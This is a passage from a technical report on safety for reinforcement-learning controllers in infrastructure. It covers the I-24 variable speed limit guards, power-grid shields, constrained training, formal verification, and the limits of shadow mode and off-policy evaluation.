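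The team then tested the policy in a simulation of the whole westbound stretch, with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different shares of obedient drivers. They next ran it in open-loop testing, or shadow mode, in which it received live data but did not control the signs. The policy began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024.

The policy appears to be frozen. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues report that they deployed the simulator-trained policy directly (*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, 2024), and the later paper describes no training on live traffic. However, Castro and Barbour state that the wider traffic system "is now learning from real-world scenarios and data inputs" (*ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, 2025). They may mean that engineers keep revising the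 system, since the team had issued 16 software releases by December 2024.

Four operating constraints apply to the signs:

- **Gradual reductions.** As drivers approach slower traffic, the limit may fall by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next. A mask enforces this. If the next sign downstream shows 40 mph, the policy can pick only 30, 40 or 50.
- **Speed matching.** The limit must stay close to the actual traffic speed. When the policy picks 30 mph, or picks 70 in dense traffic, a guard substitutes the measured speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10. If traffic is moving at 43 mph and the policy picks 30, the sign shows 50, or 40 if the next sign shows 30.
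- **Local maximum.** Some parts of the road have a maximum of 55 or 65 mph, and operators can set a lower one for roadworks. A guard clips the limit to that maximum.
- **No isolated peaks.** A sign may not show a higher limit than both of its neighbours. A guard changes 30, 60, 50 to 30, 50, 50.

The traffic management centre's software checks the constraints again before it posts the limits.

None of these guards predicts traffic, so an outdated traffic model cannot make them fail. However, their guarantee is weaker because it covers only what the signs show, not how people drive. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025) found that drivers in the fast lane were the least likely to obey the limits.

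### How often the guards changed a speed limit

Between 8 March and 8 September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each guard determined the result. "Standard" gantries have a maximum of 70 mph.

| Gantries | Policy unaltered | Speed matching | Local maximum | Isolated peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
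| Westbound, standard | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Westbound, standard, peak hours | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound, all | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Eastbound, standard | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Eastbound, standard, peak hours | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

The gap between 98% and 81% comes from six of the 34 westbound gantries, which have a lower maximum. Training treated every sign the same, so in light traffic the policy picks 70 mph on those six as well, and the guard clips it to the lower limit. The six gantries account for 18% of westbound decisions, and clipped decisions account for 16%. Engineers knew about this harmless mismatch and handled it with one line of arithmetic.

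The guards change few decisions on standard gantries partly because most hours are easy. On a clear road the policy picks 70 mph, which breaks no rule. At peak hours it picks 30 mph more often, which can trigger speed matching, and limits differ more between neighbouring signs, which can create isolated peaks. Eastbound, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions on standard gantries at peak hours, compared with 2.4% over the whole day. The peak figure is more useful for judging the policy because that is when the signs matter.

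The table also counts a masked choice as the policy's own. If the network rated 70 mph highest and the mask left it with 50 mph, the table lists that decision as "unaltered". Zhang and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the network on its own may break the rules much more often than the table suggests.

A 1.6% override rate still means roughly 1,300 corrections a day, because the 28 standard westbound gantries make about 80,000 decisions daily. The 98% that CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* describes as "effectiveness" is the share of decisions the guards left unchanged. It doesn't measure how well the signs worked.

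### Better warnings than the older algorithm

A rule-based algorithm previously controlled the signs, posting speed limits that reflected the measured traffic speed. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the learned policy on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, using a four-mile stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. The learned policy controlled the signs while the older algorithm ran in parallel on the same radar data.

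A warning counted as successful if a sign showed 30 mph to a driver who then met traffic slower than that before the next sign. The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of the cases where drivers met such traffic, and the older algorithm did so in 74.4%. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%. The learned policy also reacted faster to crashes and other unexpected slowdowns, averaging less than a minute compared with 2.15 minutes.

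This is good evidence that the learned policy, with its guards, warns drivers better than the older algorithm. Its one weakness is that traffic on those mornings was responding to the learned policy's signs and might have behaved differently under the older algorithm's.

The choice of sensor also affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues scored the learned policy with the same radar data that it used for control, its success rate appeared to be 98.0%, but the true rate was 88.6%. The radar data average out short slowdowns, so these were missing from both the policy's input and the score. Feeding camera data to the same policy would have raised the true rate to 94.0%.

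### What happened to crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report a preliminary 26% reduction in the crash rate from the year before the variable limits began, on 20 June 2023, to the year after. This figure does not compare the two algorithms, and the learned policy ran the signs for only the last three and a half months of the second year.

When the signs showed reduced limits, or would have shown them had they been installed, crashes fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. At other times they rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The paper doesn't show how it calculated the 26%, but the figure equals the difference between these two changes. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, while traffic grew by 6.6%.

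The gap measures the effect of the signs only if crashes in queues and on a clear road would otherwise have changed in the same proportion. The 14% is also uncertain. Over a year it amounts to about 190 crashes instead of 221, and if crashes occur independently, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight.

Crashes had also fallen before the learned policy took control. The State of Tennessee (2023) reported 204 crashes between 20 June and 20 August 2023, 25% fewer than in the same period of 2022.

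Later evaluations show smaller effects. Castro and Barbour report 7% fewer primary crashes and 10% fewer rear-end collisions through December 2024, with the rule-based and learned periods combined. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the system, but this figure is again for times with reduced limits. Its annual crash counts, 1,811 before and 1,679 after, show a 7% reduction, the same as Castro and Barbour's figure for primary crashes.

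Gu and Han's study has the best design. They used three other stretches of highway around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened on I-24 without the signs. Over two years, rear-end crashes were 14.0% below that estimate (1,130 instead of 1,314) and sideswipe crashes were 3.2% below. They also report 18% fewer serious-injury crashes, but their table lists 34 such crashes, more than the 29 their model predicted. Secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, fell 18%, from 213 to 174, much less than the 50% drop in Zhang and colleagues' preliminary data.

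The signs may also have slowed traffic. Gu and Han found that the median westbound delay at peak hours rose from 0.96 to 1.36 minutes per mile, and that congestion started earlier and lasted longer. They suspect the system's cautious settings contributed, though traffic also grew. Castro and Barbour found almost no change in travel times.

Variable speed limits have probably prevented some rear-end crashes on I-24. It is unknown how many more the learned policy prevented than the older algorithm would have. Gu and Han studied a two-year period that includes about 16 months of the learned policy, but they did not analyse the algorithms separately.

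### A shield for a simulated power grid

A power-grid guard has to predict the effects of an action, because the danger of disconnecting a line depends on where its power goes next. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested such a guard, called a shield, in Grid2Op, the simulator described earlier. The shield simulates one step before each action takes effect. If any line would exceed its limit, it rejects the action and, according to the paper's appendix, does nothing instead.

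In the hardest test on the 14-substation grid, a line failed and the controller had to keep the grid running for 200 steps. The flat policy picks grid actions directly, while the hierarchical one has a higher-level policy that sets goals for the grid's layout. Results are averages over 20 runs, and a load above 1 means a line is overloaded.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line load | Actions rejected per run |
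|---|---|---|---|
| Flat policy, no shield | 50 | 1.21 | none |
| Flat policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the flat policy's survival. But the shielded flat policy still overloaded lines, even though Malik describes the limit on line load as a "hard invariant". A likely reason is that the failure itself can push a line over its limit. Every available action, including doing nothing, may then leave an overload, in which case the shield has no safe action to substitute.

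The hierarchical policy hardly needed the shield in this test, so most of its advantage must have come from better decisions. A shield can remove bad actions, but it can't turn random ones into a sensible plan. In normal conditions, a controller choosing random actions survived 102 steps on average with the shield, while the flat policy survived 164 without it.

On a larger grid that the policies had not trained on, the flat policy survived all 200 steps without a shield, so the test could show little benefit from adding one. Malik did not include a do-nothing or greedy agent, although the greedy rule beat trained policies in van der Sar and colleagues' tests. The paper is also inconsistent about the load limit and about what replaces a rejected action, and it contains leftover drafting notes. Its results justify further tests of shields on grids, but the exact numbers need replication.

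The shield also had an unusually good model, since it predicted with the same simulator that ran the grid. A real control room would rely on measurements and a grid model that both contain errors.

### Guards for changing conditions

Engineers can update a guard's model as the plant changes, but they have to identify the right change. In the fouled hall, the guard's model predicted 26.7 °C after the first step and the hall reached 26.85 °C. A cooling coefficient of 0.2 explains this exactly, and a guard with that value would require u = 2.2 at the next step, which would keep the hall within the limit. But the same reading fits a clean plant whose servers now add 0.65 °C per step. A guard updated on that assumption would accept u of about 1.48, and the fouled hall would still cross the limit, reaching about 27.05 °C.

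*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) automates the updating. The software infers the current dynamics from recent data and uses them to forecast the risk of each action. It adds a safety margin using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets bounds from the size of past errors. On simulated benchmarks with hidden changes, it balanced return and safety better than the methods it was compared with. The theory concerns the average rate of safety costs, so it does not rule out a violation at any particular step.

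A 2026 method adjusts the permitted risk instead of the model. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a total safety budget for a run and sets the limit for each action at

τ = g × (remaining budget) / (remaining steps).

The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit starts at 0.1 if g is 1. If the first 40 steps use up 7, the limit drops to 3/60 = 0.05 if g is still 1, or to 0.025 if dense traffic has lowered g to 0.5. A guard replaces any action whose estimated cost exceeds this limit, τ.

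If an action within the limit always exists and the cost estimates are right, the total cost can't exceed the budget. However, unspent budget makes the guard more permissive. After 90 steps without any cost, the limit is 10/10 = 1, ten times its starting value. With a yearly budget, a cooling plant's guard could therefore allow more overheating in December because there had been little in the summer.

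In four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of change, the guard cut the average collision rate by 91.6%, from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The only baseline was the same policy without a guard. A guard with a fixed limit might have done as well, so the result is stronger evidence for guarding in general than for this way of adapting. The level of change was a poor measure of difficulty. In the merging task, the unguarded policy's collision rate was 0.199 at the third level and 0.025 at the fourth.

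Tomashevskiy proves that the guard's effect on the return stays small if it rarely overrides the policy, but doesn't report how often it did. Without override rates, operators can't tell whether most actions still came from the policy.

### The cost of caution and the remaining local optimum

A guard can rule out better ways of running the system. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that speed matching on I-24 prevents "more exotic wave dissipation designs", in which signs slow drivers well before a jam so that it can clear. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that optimal speed limits could have removed 1,234 of the 2,107 vehicle-hours of delay (58.5%) on a 5.6 km stretch of the same road. That figure comes from a traffic model, and real drivers often ignore the signs. Tennessee's traffic managers had a good reason for speed matching, since drivers can easily understand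 a limit that matches the traffic around them.

Restricting a trained policy can have side effects too. *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026) trained a policy to set both lane directions and speed limits on simulated roads, then removed some of its control without retraining it. When the policy could set only the speed limits, delay was 7.9% worse than the baseline. When it could also reverse lanes but a mask stopped it from closing a direction completely, its return was 5.3% better than the baseline. With the same mask but ordinary speed limits instead of the policy's, the return was 8.5% better. Engineers who add a guard after training therefore need to test the policy and the guard together, even if the policy worked well alone.

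Guards also do little to correct a policy stuck in a poor local optimum. In the two-chiller plant, a policy that always stays in configuration A breaks no limit, so a guard's override rate is zero.

A guard could, however, help the policy escape the local optimum if engineers train the policy with the guard in place. Suppose the guard makes the plant keep any new configuration for a minimum time, as operators might do to protect the chillers. A single switch to B then commits the plant to a longer stay. With a two-hour minimum, switching is worth 97.1, less than the 100 from staying in A. With a four-hour minimum, it is worth 101.1, so training would favour the switch. The guard would not have this effect if engineers added it after training.

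## Constraints in training and proofs before deployment

A guard corrects bad actions while the plant is running. Engineers can also try to make the policy itself safer before installation by building limits into its training or proving that it will not break them.

### A limit on average cost

Training with limits usually starts from a *constrained Markov decision process*, which gives each step a cost as well as a reward. In a data hall, the reward might be the energy saved, and the cost might be the degree-hours above 27 °C (one hour at 28 °C counts as 1). If J_r(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost, the aim is to

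maximise J_r(π), subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the cost that the operator will accept. A common method turns this limit into a price λ on each unit of cost. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, training alternates between improving the policy for

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

and correcting the price. A simple correction is

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c(π) − d)),

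where η sets the step size. Suppose the limit is 0.1 degree-hours a day, η is 100, and λ is 50 kWh per degree-hour. If the current policy averages 0.3 degree-hours a day, λ rises to 70, so the next policy has more reason to avoid overheating. If that policy averages 0.05, λ falls to 65.

This saves the designer from guessing the right penalty. The final value of λ also shows roughly how much the limit reduces performance. If λ settles at 65, tightening the limit by 0.01 degree-hours a day would increase energy use by about 0.65 kWh a day.

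The penalty weight λ may take a long time to settle. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the standard updates can overshoot the limit and oscillate around it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) states that, in some algorithms, a large change in λ also forces the program to relearn its whole value function. A mismatch between the simulator and the plant is a more serious problem for infrastructure. The limit should hold under the plant's true dynamics, which *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats as unknown, but training in a simulator enforces it only under the simulator's dynamics.

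### Rare and severe violations

A limit on the average violation allows a severe violation if it is rare enough. Suppose one policy lets the hall overheat by 0.1 degree-hours every day. Another causes no overheating on 364 days of the year but leaves the hall about 6 °C too warm for six hours on the hottest day, a total of 36.5 degree-hours. Both average 0.1 degree-hours a day, so a limit that allows the first policy also allows the second. If the second uses slightly less energy, training will favour it.

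Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses this by averaging only the worst outcomes. For the worst 1% of days, the first policy has a CVaR of 0.1. The second has a CVaR of 10, because the 36.5 degree-hours from its one bad day are averaged over the worst 3.65 days. A CVaR limit of 1 would rule out the second policy. Meeting that limit requires extra cooling on many hot days that would have turned out fine without it.

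CVaR is still an average, so it can miss a bad day that is rare enough. If the same bad day came once every ten years, the CVaR would be exactly 1 and the policy would pass. CVaR is also hard to estimate, because a year of data contains fewer than four of the days it averages over. A simulator can generate thousands of years of weather, but the result depends on how well the simulator represents extreme heat and equipment failures.

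*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists limits on the probability of exceeding a threshold and limits that apply in every state. The policy with the yearly disaster would satisfy a rule that at most 1% of days may exceed 1 degree-hour, because one day in 365 is 0.27%. Both policies would break a rule that the hall must never exceed 27 °C, but no number of test runs can show that a policy will always obey such a rule.

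### Training for a range of plants

Training can also prepare a policy for a plant that differs from the simulator. In robust training, engineers specify a set of possible plants and look for the policy whose worst result across that set is best.

The earlier valve example, x′ = 1.1x + bu, shows how this affects performance. With the policy u = −kx, the original setting of k = 1 was unstable at a valve strength of b = 2.2. If engineers expect b to lie anywhere between 1 and 2.2, k ≈ 0.69 gives the best worst-case performance, shrinking a deviation to at most 41% of its size at each step. This keeps the system stable at b = 2.2 with only a modest increase in variance at b = 1, where random disturbances produce about 19% more variance than with k = 1.

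Choosing k for a wider set of valve strengths b raises the variance at b = 1 by more. For b between 0.5 and 5, the best k is 0.4, which nearly doubles that variance. If the strongest valve in the set is 21 or more times as strong as the weakest, no fixed k stabilises them all. A policy with memory could do better by inferring b from how the temperature has responded.

The training offers no assurance outside the assumed set, although the policy may still work somewhat beyond it. With k ≈ 0.69, the temperature remains stable until b reaches about 3.05. At b = 3.2, deviations grow by 10% per step, the same rate as with the original policy at b = 2.2.

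Training over randomised simulators is usually easier. The program draws a new value of b for each episode and maximises the average return, but this average can hide a rare failure, as the limit on average cost did. Suppose 1% of the simulated plants have b = 2.2, the rest have b = 1, and each episode starts from no deviation and lasts ten steps. In units of the disturbance variance, the average squared deviation is 1.11 with k = 1 and 1.18 with k ≈ 0.69. Of these two policies, training would choose k = 1, which is unstable on the strong valve (b = 2.2).

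### What a proof establishes

A proof can cover every case within its assumptions, including cases that no test run happened to sample. Suppose disturbances push the temperature in the valve example by at most 0.9 °C per step. With b = 1 and u = −x,

|x′| ≤ 0.1|x| + 0.9.

If the deviation is at most 1 °C now, it is at most 1 °C at the next step, and therefore at every later step, whatever order the disturbances come in.

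A *Lyapunov function* proves stability in a similar way. It is a function V of the state that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces V by at least a fixed proportion, the plant must approach the target. For the undisturbed valve with b = 1, V = x² works because each step reduces V by 99%. At b = 2.2, each step raises V by 21%, so the proof fails. A *barrier certificate* instead proves that the plant never leaves a safe region. It uses the same kind of margin function as a run-time guard, but engineers check before installation that the policy preserves the margin in every state.

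With a neural policy, nobody can do this algebra by hand. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how a leading verification program does it. The engineer supplies the policy, a model of the plant, and a candidate for V, which may be another neural network. The program combines them into one function that must be positive throughout a box of states, then calculates a guaranteed lower bound on that function. If the bound is positive, the condition holds everywhere in the box. If not, the program splits the box in two and repeats the calculation on each half, processing tens of thousands of boxes at once.

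The bounds come from replacing each nonlinear function with straight lines above and below it. A common network unit outputs its input z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If z can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the upper line is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0 when the true output is 0. Splitting the range at zero removes this error, because the unit's function is a straight line on each side.

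The program can find a proof, find a counterexample, or run out of time. Running out of time does not mean that the policy is unsafe.

*Closed-loop reachability analysis* needs no candidate for V. It starts with a set of possible initial states, calculates a set that contains every state the plant could reach at the next step, and repeats the calculation from that new set. If no set, and no path between sets, includes an unsafe state, the policy is safe for that number of steps. If a new set also lies entirely inside the previous one, the policy is safe indefinitely.

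### Why large systems are hard to verify

Each extra state variable multiplies the number of boxes. Dividing every variable into ten intervals gives 10,000 boxes for four variables and 10⁵⁰ for fifty. Verifiers avoid many of these by splitting intervals only where necessary, but in the worst case the number still grows exponentially.

A larger network has more units that might be on or off, and each one loosens the bounds or creates another case to check. Thirty such units can have about a billion combinations of states. A longer horizon also makes reachability analysis harder, because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate. If every step widened the set by an unnecessary 5%, the set would be about 130 times too wide after 100 steps, which is roughly eight hours of decisions made every five minutes. Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network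 Dynamic Models*, reduced this problem by training policies to be verifiable over gradually longer periods. On five simulated tasks, they verified safety for up to about ten times as many steps as earlier methods.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes benchmarks that indicate the current scale of verification. One set, on control certificates, uses networks with two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Another, on a simulated drone, has six inputs and 275 parameters. The competition also includes an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but that task concerns small changes to one image and a single output. Proving that a controller stays safe over many steps, starting from any state in a region, is much harder.

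### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Retraining a policy that fails verification may introduce new faults elsewhere. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) proposes ReachECO, a method that changes only the parts of the policy that prevent verification.

One unusual type of policy runs as a digital circuit made of lookup tables. It divides the state space into a finite number of cells and assigns one action to each. The verifier can therefore use the exact action for every state instead of estimating a neural network's output.

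ReachECO runs a reachability analysis until it finds that some set of states might become unsafe, then looks for a different action at that point. Often it is already too late to prevent the violation, as when a car is too close to brake in time. If so, ReachECO goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe option for two steps, then for three, and so on. States from which no available action can prevent a violation go into a "losing set", which later searches avoid.

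Different failures may require different actions in the same cell. A solver therefore looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements and keeps the policy close to the original. If it finds a solution, ReachECO adds the changes to the circuit and repeats the analysis from the earliest step they could affect. Otherwise, ReachECO goes further back or reports that it found no solution.

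Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller ReachECO certifies is safe under the stated model. They also prove that the procedure always finishes, and that it finds a repair if one exists among the actions it searches and the verifier's overestimates allow it. This last result assumes that the solver does not time out.

They tested nine controllers on three simulated tasks, and ReachECO certified all nine:

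| Task | Controllers | State variables | Time for repair and proof | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 5 | 2 | 2 s on average with a known losing set, 19 s without | 8% or 13% of states |
| Steering around obstacles | 1 | 4 | 42 s | 39 cells |
| Docking a spacecraft | 3 | 4 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells |

Before repair, the car-following controllers collided in between 12% and 33% of 1,000 test runs. After repair, they collided in none, and the average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Repeated retraining and verification with the same known losing set also produced certified controllers, but took 25 seconds on average and changed the action in 97% of states. A different retraining method that did not use the losing set never eliminated all collisions in tests.

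Recording losing states cut the average time for repair and proof from 163 seconds to 29 seconds on a smaller version of the car-following task. The 19-second result on the full task also relied on a hint from Kresse and colleagues, which told the program to consider only full braking as a replacement action.

The steering task is the best argument for verification. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but at the 95% confidence level that result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. The verifier found a possible collision at the third step. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the repair removed rare failures or only satisfied an overcautious calculation, because test runs almost never visited some of the repaired cells.

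The car-following task also shows how much a proof depends on its model. The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration of gravity. If it approaches the car ahead at 30 m/s, it needs 4.5 metres to match that car's speed. At a more realistic 8 m/s², it would need 56 metres. The proof also assumes that the car ahead never changes speed, so although it is correct for the model, it does not establish safety on a real road.

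### Proofs for buildings and power grids

The closest cooling example is a simulation of eight small houses in Morocco with a total floor area of 256 m². In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained a neural policy to choose 16 heating and cooling set points from 84 state variables. They report a certificate that the houses stay between 20 and 26 °C.

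Ziadi and colleagues start from recorded states and the temperatures that followed. If a new state is close to a recorded one, and neither the policy nor the building can amplify the difference too much, the next temperature must also be close to the recorded one. They calculate that the two can differ by at most 0.997 °C. To guarantee that the new temperature stays within the limits, every recorded next temperature must lie at least that far inside them, between 20.997 and 25.003 °C.

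This is not a proof for the simulated houses. The paper estimates the building's sensitivity from the largest response in its data, and the true maximum may be larger. It also measures coverage by the distance from each recorded state to its nearest neighbour. If the records contain only 22.00, 22.01, 24.00 and 24.01 °C, every record has a neighbour within 0.01 °C, but a room at 23 °C is about 1 °C from all of them. Finally, the paper supports the requirement on recorded temperatures by reporting that all temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, which is a weaker condition.

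Ziadi and colleagues report that one policy cut energy use by 27.6% and another cut comfort violations by 67%, but they certified neither. They instead certified a version of the second policy retrained with 99% of the reward's weight on comfort, and they give no energy figure for it. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) argues that developers should state the safe range and report violations in the same terms as the guarantee. They should also report savings for the policy they certify.

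An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, gave a narrower but more convincing proof. They replaced a learned controller for a simulated five-zone building of 463 m² with a decision tree, because a program can check every branch of a tree. They proved that the set point is below the room's temperature when the room is too warm and above it when the room is too cold. The check found and corrected 88 faulty branches for Tucson's climate and found none for Pittsburgh's. The proof does not cover whether a comfortable room would stay comfortable. They estimated from samples that it would do so about 95% of the time at the next 15-minute step, which does not imply 95% for a whole day.

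For power grids, *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) used a Lyapunov condition to design a neural controller that stabilises a simulated grid of 39 buses (connection points), and found that controllers without the condition could be unstable. *Lyapunov-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Power System Transient Stability* (2021) extended a related approach to 300 buses. Training took 872 seconds, only slightly longer than the 735 seconds for 39 buses. But encouraging a network to satisfy a condition during training does not prove that it always will. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a full reachability analysis of a 30-bus grid, but does not mention a learned controller in that analysis.

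*Safety Verification and Optimization in Industrial Drive Systems* (2025) lists storm-water ponds and traffic lights among the applications of Uppaal Stratego, a verification tool that includes reinforcement learning.

These systems are either much smaller than most real installations or have weaker guarantees. ReachECO's largest examples have four state variables, whereas DeepMind's BCOOLER used 50 measurements to choose actions with 12 parts, and a large transmission grid has thousands of buses. No one appears to have published a closed-loop proof for a learned controller on a working cooling plant, grid, water network or motorway.

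### What makes a proof out of date

The proof that the valve keeps the temperature within 1 °C depends on three assumptions: the valve's strength is 1, disturbances stay within 0.9 °C, and the policy is u = −x. Changing any one of them can break the guarantee:

| Change | Guaranteed limit on the deviation |
|---|---|
| None | 1 °C |
| Valve strength rises to 1.5 | 1.5 °C |
| Disturbances reach 1.2 °C | 1.33 °C |
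| An update changes the policy to u = −0.8x | 1.29 °C |

The temperature remains stable in every case, so operators might not notice that the original guarantee no longer holds. Engineers can allow for some drift in advance. For example, the 1 °C limit holds for any valve strength between 1 and 1.2. To cover strengths up to 1.5, they would have to loosen the limit to 1.5 °C or redesign the policy.

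A proof also usually assumes that the measurements are correct. In the hypothetical data hall with a drifting sensor, the hall could have overheated despite a proof that the sensor's reading would stay near 25 °C. Rounding can also matter. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so a policy that only just satisfies a limit in the proof may cross it in operation. A small safety margin normally prevents this.

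A policy can perform poorly even when it has been proven safe and all the proof's assumptions hold. In the two-chiller plant, the policy stuck in configuration A could be proven never to let the building overheat. ReachECO would leave the policy stuck there, because it keeps the policy as close to the original as it can.

Proofs are hard to keep current when a policy is retrained or learns continually. ReachECO's slowest proof took 65 minutes, so engineers could verify a new policy every day for an equally simple plant, but they could not keep up with a learner that changes every five minutes. One solution is to prove a property that holds whatever the network learns. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a building controller that learns every night inside a fixed safety envelope. A proof that depends only on such an envelope remains valid when the policy changes, but a change to the building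 might still invalidate it.

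## What trial operation and monitoring can show

A proof covers a model of the plant, and only operation can show whether the real plant still matches that model. But operating evidence builds up slowly, and engineers know least about a new controller when they first connect it, so they usually introduce it in stages and give it more authority at each one.

### From simulation to wider use

| Stage | What the policy controls | Faults that engineers can find | Faults that they can miss |
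|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | A model of the plant | Bad decisions in the simulated conditions | Errors in the model |
| Hardware test | A model, through the real control computer | Late commands, lost messages, wrong units | Errors in the model |
| Shadow mode | Nothing | Bad input data, strange commands, frequent guard corrections | A bad response from the plant |
| Advice to operators | Whatever the operators accept | Missing limits, bad advice that operators notice or follow | Harm from advice that they reject |
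| Limited authority | A few units or a narrow range of settings | A bad response within that range | Trouble outside it |
| Wider use | The whole plant, then other sites | Seasonal problems, conflicts with other controllers | Rare failures |

*LC-Opt*, by Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025), is an example of the first stage. It simulates the liquid cooling of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and can run learned and conventional controllers on the same model. That makes comparisons fair, but an error in the model affects every controller.

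Hardware tests look for duller faults, which are common. In the commercial test building mentioned earlier, failures often came from communication errors.

The advice stage shows how the real plant responds, but only to the recommendations that operators choose to follow. If they follow the policy in 90% of mild hours and 20% of hot ones, the record will contain little evidence about hot weather. Giving the policy limited authority has a similar weakness. When the learned policy in the Chinese data centre ran four cooling units per room, the other units could make up for its mistakes, which was no longer possible once it ran them all.

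*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes data-centre software that simulates the actions proposed by several policies before choosing one. An operator can approve the action, change it or switch to a conservative backup. The paper reports energy savings of up to 4.09% on a real cooling system, with no breach of its service limits. Checking each action in advance is sensible, but the software uses the same model to train the policies and to check their actions, so one error in the model could get through both steps.

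### Why shadow mode cannot show the plant's response

On Interstate 24, shadow mode let engineers check the policy's speed limits before any driver saw them. Data from shadow mode, however, show only how the system responds to the controller actually running it.

The earlier valve example shows what engineers can miss. The temperature deviation follows x′ = 1.1x + bu, and the valve's effect b has risen to 2.2. The baseline controller uses u = −0.5x, which removes each deviation in one step. The policy in shadow mode would use u = −x. When a disturbance warms the water by 0.2 °C, the baseline moves the valve by 0.1 and the policy proposes 0.2, so the log fills with small proposals that look reasonable.

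Once the policy takes over, every deviation changes sign and grows by 10% at each step. After 20 steps, a deviation of 0.2 °C has grown to 1.3 °C. The shadow log contained no sign of this because the baseline kept correcting the temperature before the policy's commands could have any effect.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with software that decides when a car should brake. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary. An assessor has to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, so the answer depends on the model.

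### Estimating a new policy's return from old records

Off-policy evaluation tries to estimate the return of a new policy π from the records of an old policy μ. One method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to recorded runs that the new policy would have been more likely to produce:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, with wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) / μ(aₜ|sₜ).

Here n is the number of runs, Gᵢ is the return of run i, and Π multiplies the ratios for all the steps in that run. The estimate needs no model of the plant. It is right on average if the old policy sometimes takes every action that the new one might take, and if the log includes everything that influenced the old policy's choices.

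Suppose the old policy chose between 7 °C and 9 °C at random with equal probability at each step, and the new one would choose 9 °C with probability 0.6. Each step multiplies a recorded run's weight by 1.2 if the old policy chose 9 °C and by 0.8 if it chose 7 °C. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows to 1.04ᵀ after T steps. The n recorded runs then estimate the new policy's performance roughly as precisely as n/1.04ᵀ runs under the new policy would.

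For one-hour runs (12 steps), 1.04ᵀ is 1.6, so 16 hours of records give about as much information as ten hours of running the new policy. For one-day runs (288 steps), it is about 80,000, so 220 years of records give about as much information as a single day. A typical recorded day has a weight of about 0.003, and the estimate depends on extremely rare days with very large weights. If the new policy would choose 9 °C 90% of the time, the factor is 379 even for one-hour runs.

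The problem is even worse in most plants, because their baseline controller follows fixed rules and always takes the same action in a given state. No weighting can recover the outcomes of actions that were never taken. Zhang and colleagues point out in their DCVerse paper that a value function trained on such records has to extrapolate. Engineers can cap the weights or fill the gaps with a model, but both can bias the estimate.

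Off-policy evaluation is therefore most useful for small changes with quick effects. It does not help with rare failures, because if the old records contain no failures, importance sampling estimates the new policy's failure rate as zero, whatever the weights.

### How much a failure-free record proves

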